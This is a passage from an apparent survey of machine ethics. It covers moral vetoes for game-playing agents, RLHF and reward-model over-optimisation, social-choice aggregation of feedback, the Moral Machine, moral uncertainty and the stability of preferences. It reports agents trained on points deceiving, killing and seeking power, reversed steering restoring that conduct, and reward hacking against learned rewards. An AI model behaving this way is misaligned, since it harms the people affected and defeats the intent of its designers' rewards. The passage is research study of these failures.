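
RoBERTa's veto cut immorality by 39%. (The paper's text also gives a figure of 64%, which its results don't support.) A veto based on the annotators' labels removed nearly all of the immorality, so most of what remained under RoBERTa's veto came from the model's mistakes. RoBERTa's only input was the command, which didn't include who owned the lamp.

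Replacing this model with one trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS raised total immorality from 1.90 to 2.44, but lowered the part due to the most serious acts from 0.054 to 0.040. A model that rates how pleasant a scenario is may miss many small wrongs and still be better at detecting the most serious ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the veto made agents behave better without reducing their performance. But none of the agents completed even 4% of the games on average, so their performance could not have fallen much. The human experts finished the games and scored 14.12 for immorality, although their walkthroughs contained few unnecessary wrongs. A more capable agent would therefore face many more choices between obeying the veto and making progress.

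In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 games with labels for deception, killing, seeking power and other behaviour. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained new agents on ten of MACHIAVELLI's test games. One agent learned only from game points. Another learned with Pan's "artificial conscience", which lowers the Q-values of acts that a moral model flags, but by much less than the Jiminy Cricket veto did.

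Mujtaba's own method leaves the trained agent unchanged and adjusts its choices while it plays. A classifier predicts which acts involve a given kind of wrong, such as killing. The final probability of each act is a weighted average of the agent's probability and one that is higher for acts the classifier predicts to be innocent. In the results, points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

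| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Adjusted in play, equal weights | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Adjusted in play, classifier only | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Training the agent to earn points made it commit far more violations than a random agent. Mujtaba and colleagues consider their adjustment superior to the artificial conscience because it leads to fewer violations, but it does so mostly by stopping the agent from making progress in the game. With the classifier in full control, the agent earned no more points than a random one. The artificial conscience kept 93% of the points and removed about 91% of the violations above the random level. This comparison is slightly unfair to the adjusted agents, because each targeted only one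 kind of wrong and the table averages over all kinds. On killing alone, the classifier's violation score was 50, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience.

Adjusting an agent in play has the advantage that a designer can change its values without retraining it, but so can anyone else who controls the weights. When the team reversed its method, the agent with the artificial conscience went back to deceiving and killing almost as much as the one trained only on points. Suppressing one wrong can also encourage another. Deception tended to rise as killing fell, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a murder.

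### Training on human comparisons

The largest use of a learned score as the reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes its two steps. People compare pairs of answers, and researchers fit a reward model to their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while discouraging it from moving too far from where it started. One way to write the second step is

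$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]\le K$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer, *r̂* is the learned reward, *π*<sub>0</sub> is the original model and *π* is the new one. *D<sub>KL</sub>*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the original ones, and *K* is the limit on that movement. The method joins expected utility maximisation to learning from labelled examples. People's choices supply the utility function that decision theory leaves open, and an optimiser does the rest. No game theory is involved.

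The labels record which reply someone preferred, and moral judgement is only one influence on that preference. Someone who compares two replies to "Should I tell my sister about her husband's affair?" may prefer one because it is kinder, better informed or longer, and the label doesn't record the reason. Comparisons also have no zero point, so the reward model can't distinguish two good replies from two terrible ones that differ by the same amount. A designer who wanted to use the reward as a veto would need other evidence to set the threshold. An agent also needs judgements about its actions, but most of these comparisons concern what a model writes.

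### Explicit moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) object in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* that human feedback leaves a model's values implicit, so nobody can inspect them, and that the raters may not be representative. They instead wrote moral rewards by hand, which let them test whether a moral reward can shape an agent's behaviour without also having to account for possible errors in a learned score.

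They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. They didn't name the game in the prompt, and they labelled the choices "action1" and "action2". The opponent always copied the model's previous move. They compared four rewards over 1,000 rounds of training, with five runs of each.

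| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | To cooperate, and almost never break the rule |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Its own points, with the same −3 penalty | To cooperate about half the time, and avoid breaking the rule |

Defecting gains the model 1 point in the current round whatever the opponent does, so a penalty of 3 is more than enough. With a penalty of 0.5, the model would still gain by breaking the rule, at least in the short run. The designer has to know how much the model would gain from the wrong act before choosing the penalty, and designers rarely know this outside a payoff table.

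The team then tested the models on four other games with different payoffs and new names for the actions. Models trained on the rule alone applied it well in the new games. They mostly defected against opponents who had just defected, but almost never against those who had cooperated, so they were responding to the opponent's behaviour rather than cooperating with everyone.

Models trained on the players' combined points cooperated in every game, including one where the best combined result required defecting. They had been trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where "cooperate" and "do what is best for both players" lead to the same action, so training rewarded both rules equally. The models' behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", which suggests that some of what they had learned was tied to the words. Tennant and colleagues also acknowledge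 that their method requires somebody to specify the rewards for each environment, whereas people can give feedback on anything they can read.

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, moved from games to written dilemmas, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled which of two acts a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. The model gained 3 points for a choice that matched its theory and lost 1 for a mismatch. It could gain up to 2 more points by using the theory's typical vocabulary.

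On 50 new dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics copy never improved on its starting score of 0.586. The score measures how far a model's choices favour one theory over the other two, so 0.964 doesn't mean the model answered 96% of the dilemmas as a utilitarian would.

An and Du describe the new dilemmas as outside the training distribution, but they came from the same dataset. They also reported each copy's best result on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which overstates the method's performance. The deontological copy did best halfway through training and then got worse. The model's explanations are hard to use as evidence of its reasons, because the vocabulary reward gave it points for using utilitarian words whether or not those words influenced its choice.

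The evidence for carry-over is therefore modest. A simple rule transferred between similar games, a broader goal transferred only as a habit of cooperating, and the *homo moralis* model that Lu and colleagues trained on worked answers only partly kept its intended preferences. Weaker interventions seem to do less. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) had language-model agents play alongside others that set a cooperative example, and found that raising the share of cooperative agents had no significant overall effect on how much the rest invested in a later one-off game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that agents given an explicit moral context often failed to act on it when doing so lowered their payoffs, which is when a moral model needs to make a difference.

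### Why maximising a score is riskier than predicting with it

A hand-written reward can be badly chosen, but a learned one also contains errors, and an agent that maximises it will tend to choose plans that the errors make look better than they are. Suppose the robot has ten equally good plans, and a moral model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error. If the robot picks a plan at random, the average error in its score is zero. If it picks the plan with the highest score, that plan is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With 100 plans, the figure is about 2.5. The model is equally accurate in each case, and the overrating comes from selecting the plan with the largest error in its favour.

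This need not do harm. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-scoring of ten plans is better than an average one by about 1.1 standard deviations, though it falls short of its score by the same amount. Serious trouble comes from rare plans whose scores are badly wrong. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is of a strange kind that scores +10 but is really worth −10. For the other plans, true values and errors both average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

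| Plans the robot compares | Average score of its choice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −5.5 |

A moderate search helps, but a thorough one usually finds and chooses a strange plan. The score keeps rising as this happens, so it can't be used to detect the problem. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't help much either, because a test set of 100 random plans has only about a 10% chance of containing a strange one. The ETHICS model that rated the death of everyone on Earth above a car accident could make such a mistake with little effect on its test score.

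Researchers have found the same rise and fall in experiments with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by using a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored its answers with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but beyond a certain point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

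For reinforcement learning, they could describe the gain in gold score by

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy's size and training data. If *α* were 2 and *β* were 1, the gain would peak at about 2.7 when *d* is 2.7, and disappear completely when *d* reaches 7.4. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount, so a more capable agent didn't avoid the problem.

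Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the same formula fits them well. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

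These experiments measured general preferences between answers, not moral judgements. There is no obvious reason to expect moral scores to be safer, since they too are learned from a limited set of labels, and an optimiser can search far beyond the cases people judged.

### Remedies and their results

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty. Researchers train several reward models and distrust a high score when the models disagree. Suppose three models score one plan 9, 8 and 1, and another plan 5, 5 and 5. The averages are 6 and 5, so an agent that maximises the average picks the first plan. An agent that goes by the lowest score picks the second, and so does an agent that subtracts a tenth of the variance from the average, because the first plan then gets 6 − 1.27 = 4.73 and the second still gets 5.

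According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that cautious rules of this kind can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy. The rules don't eliminate it, because all the models share some errors. If people labelled the examples without knowing who was listening to the robot's gossip, every model trained on those labels may confidently make the same mistake.

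Caution during training can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied models that first learn from a fixed set of data and then continue training on their own new answers. It reports that keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage can increase reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure) in the second stage, which researchers had assumed it would make safer. The increase occurred when the new answers were unlike the data that the reward model had learned from.

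Another remedy is to limit the optimisation itself. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence, so it seemed to work no better than stopping early. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the limit should depend on how many comparisons people have made. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. They prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

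$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the limit on divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of ten random answers has a divergence of about 1.4, so it can gain at most 1.67*σ*. With perfect information it would gain 1.54*σ*, which is close to the limit.

By the same formula, extra labels add little to the maximum gain. If *p* is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.2*σ*, and ten times as many allow up to 4.7*σ*, only 12% more. With 300,000 comparisons, raising *K* above about 8.7 doesn't increase the maximum gain and only adds to the risk of over-optimisation.

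Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and did better than the alternative formulas they tried. But the theory describes average gains when rewards follow a bell curve, and it does not model rare, catastrophic plans. A limit that gives the best average result could still be too loose for an agent that might do something irreversible.

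A stricter limit is to use learned scores only to break ties, as Freedman's kidney optimiser did. A robot's designer could similarly use the learned score only to choose from a short list of plans that people have approved. This loses much of the benefit of an optimiser, because the robot will never find a good plan that nobody thought of.

People can also supply new labels as the agent learns, but it is hard to choose which cases they should label. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which having people label the cases where several reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing cases at random. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, perhaps because they all started from the same language model.

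A more promising approach may be to label whatever the optimiser is about to choose. In the earlier example, people labelling random plans would have to look at about 1,000 to find a strange one, but a robot that searched 1,000 plans would usually rank a strange one first, so one label on its top choice is as useful as hundreds on random plans. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved doesn't apply to these labels, because they assumed that researchers choose the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. However, the person labelling still has to see what is wrong with the plan, and the top-ranked plans will include those whose faults are hardest to see from a description.

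## Whose judgement should the machine follow when people or theories disagree?

A robot that learns from its owner's labels learns that owner's moral views, and another owner might have labelled the same plans differently. In 2017 Conitzer and colleagues mentioned several ways to handle such disagreement. A designer can use the values of one person or group, settle each choice by a vote among models of many people's values, or use only the values that everybody shares.

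These can all give different answers. Suppose three people share a household robot, and it hears a neighbour admit that he still drives although his doctor has told him to stop. The robot can say nothing, warn the man's daughter, or urge him to tell her himself.

| Person | Thinks best | Thinks acceptable | Thinks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Say nothing | Urge him | Warn her |
| Tom | Warn her | Urge him | Say nothing |
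| Jo | Warn her | Urge him | Say nothing |

If the robot follows its buyer, Mira, it says nothing. If the three vote, it warns the daughter. If it does only what all three accept, it urges the neighbour to tell the daughter, which is nobody's first choice. If Tom thought this was wrong too, because someone could die as a result of the delay, no option would be acceptable to everyone and the robot would need another method.

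Choosing the method is itself a moral decision. A vote lets two people overrule Mira on something she considers a betrayal, while requiring unanimity lets any one of them block a warning that could save a life.

### Counting the votes

A designer who holds a vote still has to choose a rule for counting the votes. Social choice theory studies such rules, and more generally how to combine people's preferences or judgements into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

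| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each voter who ranks it first and 1 for each who ranks it second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C because it has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs rule compares two options at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

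A better rule would not remove the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. He required that if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking does too, and that the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet these conditions. A rule that avoids dictatorship usually has to let people's opinions of C affect whether A ranks above B.

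### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to let models of people vote used data from the Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and the site collected about 40 million choices from people in 233 countries and territories.

Awad and colleagues published the main results in 2018. Across the world, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by country, and the researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. People in North America and much of Europe were more inclined to let the car stay on course. People in a cluster of East Asian and Islamic countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger one for sparing people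 who were obeying the law. People in Latin American and French-influenced countries more strongly preferred to spare women and the physically fit, and less strongly preferred to spare humans over pets. People in poorer countries were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare those of high status.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used part of the data to build a system that could make such choices. It works in four steps:

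1. It collects pairwise choices. The dataset had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people. It describes each outcome by 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, athletes and dogs.
2. It learns a preference model for each person, consisting of one weight per number.
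3. It averages all 1.3 million sets of weights into a summary model.
4. When a car faces a new dilemma, the system uses the summary model to work out how people would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

The car would use this system only after it had ruled out every technical way of avoiding the crash, and only if the law didn't settle the matter. In each person's model, the utility of an outcome *x* is the weighted sum *β* · *x*, and the probability that the person chooses *x* over *z* is

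$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A utility lead of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 84%.

The choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with a summary model of this kind, the outcome with the highest average utility wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters and all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The theorem covers the Borda count but not instant runoff, which can penalise an option for gaining support. The rules disagreed about the 23 voters because those voters formed groups with conflicting rankings. The third step averages the preferences of such groups before the vote, so the system's vote amounts to maximising average utility.

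Averaging people's utilities can change which option wins. Suppose two people prefer A by 1 unit of utility, so that each would choose it 84% of the time, while a third prefers B by 3 units and would almost always choose it. If the three voted many times, A would get about 56% of the votes. But B's average utility is higher by a third of a unit, so the system chooses B.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how closely the summary matches the vote, not whether the individual models are accurate or the choices are right. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the 23 weights in each model. When the team tested the learning step on artificial voters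 with 20 features, it found the correct winner only 74.6% of the time with 30 answers per voter.

Noothigattu and colleagues pointed to later work by Kim and colleagues as a way to make up for the shortage of answers. Kim and colleagues' method assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so each person's model can learn from all the answers, and it predicted choices in the Moral Machine data more accurately. Noothigattu and colleagues also pointed to a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, which involved a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The participants also knew much more about the decisions than visitors to a website know about car crashes.

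Much of the criticism concerns how researchers have used the data. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said the experiment's purpose was purely descriptive, yet he and two of his colleagues also worked on the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose. Their system therefore faces the same objection as Delphi, that it turns the average opinion into an instruction without any argument that this opinion is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that the team claimed only that the system's decisions were "credible", which is not the same as ethical.

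The designers' values also affect the result. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* argues that leaving out race and ethnicity was an ethical choice, and that the resulting values neither describe a culture accurately nor are grounded in ethics. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that including gender and profession is contentious. They also regret that the dilemmas contain no probabilities or degrees of harm, so the system can't learn how people would weigh a small risk of death against a certain broken leg. Because every respondent counts equally, a country's influence on the average depends on how many of its people visited the website.

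### Drawing from a range of views

Freedman's 2020 method for kidney exchange keeps some of the disagreement that averaging removes. The earlier kidney study gave each kind of patient one fixed score, whereas Freedman used the same survey answers to estimate a bell-shaped distribution of the weights that people give to age, drinking and cancer. Whenever a new patient–donor pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent a view that someone in the surveyed population might hold, not the donor's own. The algorithm still maximises the number of transplants first.

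A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks always wins a tie against one who drinks heavily when the scores are fixed, but the heavy drinker sometimes wins when the weights are drawn, because some respondents would have chosen him.

To compare the methods, Freedman ranked the eight kinds of patient by the weights drawn for each donation and recorded the recipient's rank, where 1 is best. Over 50 simulations of five years each, the median average rank was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 when the algorithm treated all patients equally. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. This test favours the new method because the ranks are based on the drawn weights, which only that method uses. Asking the respondents which of the three policies they preferred would be more informative.

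Drawing weights at random gives minority views some influence, much as Diamond's coin toss gives each patient a chance, but it doesn't find compromises. If the household robot followed one of its three owners at random, it would warn the daughter two times in three and otherwise say nothing. It would never urge the neighbour to tell her himself, although that is the only act all three owners accept.

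### Can a crowd judge better than its members?

So far, the reason for combining judgements has been to treat people fairly. The other reason is that individual mistakes may cancel out, as Conitzer and colleagues hope.

A theorem by the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet shows when this works. Suppose an odd number *n* of judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

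$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Three judges who are each independently right 60% of the time give a correct majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65%. With 101 such judges, the figure rises to about 98%, because scattered mistakes are outvoted. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, majority voting amplifies their mistakes, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

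Real judges are likely to be good on some questions and bad on others. Suppose each is right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but a prejudice they share lowers this to 40% on the rest. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on those affected by the prejudice, so it is right about 80% of the time. The people the prejudice is directed against would be better off with one judge picked at random, who would decide correctly 40% of the time, and adding more judges to the majority vote makes their position worse.

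The theorem also assumes that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what the judges think. If "right" just meant "approved by most people", the majority would be right by definition and there would be nothing to discover. If there were no correct answers, it would make no sense to call a judge right 60% of the time. Even if there are correct answers, Delphi's critics are right that we have no independent way to check them, so nobody knows whether people are right more or less than half the time. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) compares moral theory with physics. If the comparison holds, a popular vote would give us a "folk morality" about as accurate as the physics we would get by polling the public.

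The argument is more convincing if a person's correct answer is just the one she would give on reflection. Combining many answers then removes a lot of careless mistakes, but not prejudices that would survive reflection.

### Compromise or evidence

Robinson shows why moral disagreement is hard to handle by comparing it with two simpler kinds. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a machine should treat their opinions as evidence about whether it is open. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, and the machine should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either approach. Designers could also apply a moral theory or principle regardless of what the people affected think, but this is hard to justify when people disagree about the theory itself.

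An opinion can count differently as evidence than as part of a fair compromise. Suppose Jo thinks the robot should warn the neighbour's daughter only because Tom told her it should. As evidence, her opinion adds almost nothing to his. But she is a member of the household and has to live with the decision, so a fair compromise might give her an equal vote.

One argument for compromise is that it is safer, because people are more likely to accept the result. Robinson replies that no method of compromise guarantees acceptance, and that a method that treats opinions as evidence can also give everyone an equal say. Another argument is that compromise doesn't assume that moral facts exist, which many people doubt. Arguably, a machine deciding under moral disagreement shouldn't presuppose this or any other contested moral claim. But people may also disagree about whether to compromise, so it is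 hard to see how any method could meet this standard.

Robinson argues that the choice between seeking a fair compromise and giving more weight to some people's opinions is best understood in terms of moral risk. If there are moral facts, a robot that only looks for a fair compromise may do something seriously wrong because most of the household favours it. But a robot that gives some people's opinions more weight because they seem more reliable is treating the others unequally for no good reason if there are no moral facts.

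### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

A machine that treats disagreement as evidence will often remain unsure which moral theory is right, and still has to act. The most popular proposal for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to a given theory. This applies the expected utility formula to moral uncertainty, with theories in place of outcomes:

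$$EC(a)=\sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(a)$$

Here *C*(*T<sub>i</sub>*) is the machine's confidence in theory *T<sub>i</sub>*, and *CW<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of act *a* according to that theory.

In Robinson's example, Emma thinks that she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they aren't. Suppose a machine advising them gives each view a probability of 50%, and the numbers are as follows.

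| Act | If they are obliged to give | If they aren't | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the money away | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Go on holiday | −10 | 0 | −5 |

The machine recommends giving the money away, because breaking a real obligation would be much worse than missing a holiday unnecessarily. It would recommend the same if it assigned Emma only a 10% chance of being right, since giving would then score −0.9 and the holiday −1. A theory that most people reject can therefore control the decision if the stakes under that theory are high enough.

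This depends on comparing the −10 in one column with the −1 in the other. Doubling Bob's utilities changed who should get the concert ticket without changing his preferences, and the same problem arises with theories. If we multiply Fred's column by 20, his ranking of the acts stays the same, but the score for giving becomes −10 and the score for the holiday becomes −5, so the machine recommends the holiday. Neither theory includes a way to convert its units into the other's. Some theories have no units because they only rank acts from better to worse.

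In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) implemented a version of the method that tries to solve both problems. If a theory only ranks acts, each act's score is the number of acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so three acts ranked in order score 2, 0 and −2. The method then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation to put all the theories on a common scale.

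Takeshita and colleagues were following a 2017 proposal by Kyle Bogosian, who wanted the standard deviation to come from a large and representative set of acts so that a theory could still treat one particular choice as unusually important. They found such a set difficult to choose and used only the acts under consideration. When there are just two acts, this removes every difference in stakes. Emma's scores of 0 and −10 become 0 and −2, and Fred's scores of −1 and 0 become −2 and 0. The acts tie when both views are equally likely, and otherwise the machine follows the likelier view, without the caution that had distinguished the method from a simple vote among theories.

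Takeshita and colleagues trained one version of a language model on each of the utilitarian, deontological and virtue parts of ETHICS. They weighted the three models equally because a survey had found roughly equal support for the corresponding theories among philosophers. On the short commonsense questions in ETHICS, the individual models scored between 71.5% and 77.1%, and the combination scored 82.3%. If the three models made independent mistakes, a majority vote among them would score about 84%. The improvement may therefore come from their errors cancelling out, as in Condorcet's theorem, rather than from weighing moral stakes.

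Agreement with common sense is also an awkward measure of success, because the team wanted to use theories partly so that a machine could correct common sense where it is wrong. The utilitarian labels recorded how pleasant a scenario was for one person, not its effect on everyone's wellbeing. In a small further test, three doctoral students in philosophy compared both systems' answers with their own judgements. They found the combined model right on 14 of 16 pairs of cases and Delphi right on 13. All three thought that neither system would help an expert in ethics, because neither gives reasons.

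### Aggregation in language models

Companies that train language models on human feedback also combine many people's judgements, often without deliberately choosing a rule. In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues argued that these companies should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. The standard method assumes that people's choices reflect one true reward plus random noise, so it treats a disagreement about values like a careless mistake. Training a model to follow a written constitution doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide who writes it.

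According to the paper, better aggregation should make AI systems fairer, more widely accepted and more accurate, especially about facts. One option it suggests for controversial questions is a voting rule that picks several winning answers, which the model then lists together. The paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test whether its proposals would have these benefits.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of later research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard Bradley–Terry reward model behaves like a Borda count. With unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each answer, it ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. Real reward models have limited data and less freedom, so they match this ranking only approximately. A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable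 over those that some love and others hate. This is attractive as a compromise, but critics say it rewards blandness.

Rewarding each answer according to its average win rate makes the result depend on which alternatives people see. Suppose a user learns that her sister's husband is having an affair and asks whether to tell her sister. Answer A is to tell her, answer B is to give the husband a chance to confess first, and 55% of people prefer A. Now add B′, a clumsier paraphrase of B. The same 55% prefer A to both versions of B, the other 45% prefer both versions to A, and everyone prefers B to B′. A still wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% against A and 100% against B′, an average of 72.5%, so B now gets the highest reward although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

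Halpern and colleagues think this problem arises especially naturally in training language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer. Strong optimisation can then magnify even a small error in the rewards. Researchers have proposed alternatives such as Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises the model against people's pairwise preferences without first reducing them to a single score.

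Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they train the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. A beats both B and B′, so it wins again, but the ranking would be the same if only 1% of people preferred B instead of 45%.

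## Are people's moral answers stable enough to learn from?

Every method of combining people's judgements starts from labels and relies on each label reflecting something the person values. That value also has to be stable, because a household robot will act on its owner's labels months after she gives them. If she calls an act wrong on Monday and acceptable on Thursday, although nothing relevant has changed, what the robot learns depends on which day she was asked.

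Suppose researchers ask two robot owners the same question ten times each. One alternates between "wrong" and "acceptable", so the case is probably a close call for her. The other says "wrong" five times and then "acceptable" five times, so she may have changed her mind. Both gave each answer five times, but the first owner's robot should treat the case as a near tie, while the second owner's should probably follow her later answers. Researchers can't see either pattern if they ask each question only once, as in Freedman's kidney survey.

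### The same questions for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared in every session. The team changed the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions on the screen to make the repeats harder to notice. In the larger of two experiments, each of the six questions appeared twice per session, or up to 20 times in all.

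The team measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a question that match their most common answer. Someone who chooses patient A 16 times out of 20 is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, and a person who tossed a fair coin 20 times would score about 59% on average.

The larger experiment's results cover 52 people. On three questions written to be easy, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on average. On three written to divide people, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Two answers picked at random from the same person would differ more often than these figures suggest, about a fifth of the time on the least stable question, because either could be the unusual one. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six questions. In the smaller experiment, with 19 people and simpler patients, people gave their usual answer 90% of the time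 on average on the one question that really divided them.

Accidental selections don't explain much of this instability. The larger experiment asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either. Answers that took at least nine seconds were about as stable as the rest, and on the hard questions people spent longer on their unusual answers than on their usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case).

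The best predictor of stability was how close the choice was. The team estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about a patient, then used those weights to score both patients. On the hard questions, people whose scores for the two patients were closer gave less stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. This is slightly circular, because the repeated answers helped determine the weights, and changing answers to a question tends to pull the two scores together.

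Unstable answers to close cases are a serious problem for learning from human-labelled examples. To find out how many years of life a person would trade against a dependent child, researchers need to ask questions near the point where her choice switches, which is where her answers are least reliable. Some of the instability may come from the reshuffled screens rather than the passage of time, since each repeated question came later and on a reshuffled screen.

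### Models trained on different days

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across every possible pair of patients. Models trained on only 60 answers will differ somewhat even if the person is perfectly consistent. To allow for this, the team simulated people who always followed a fixed rule and trained models on their answers too. The table gives the average agreement for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

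| Models compared | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
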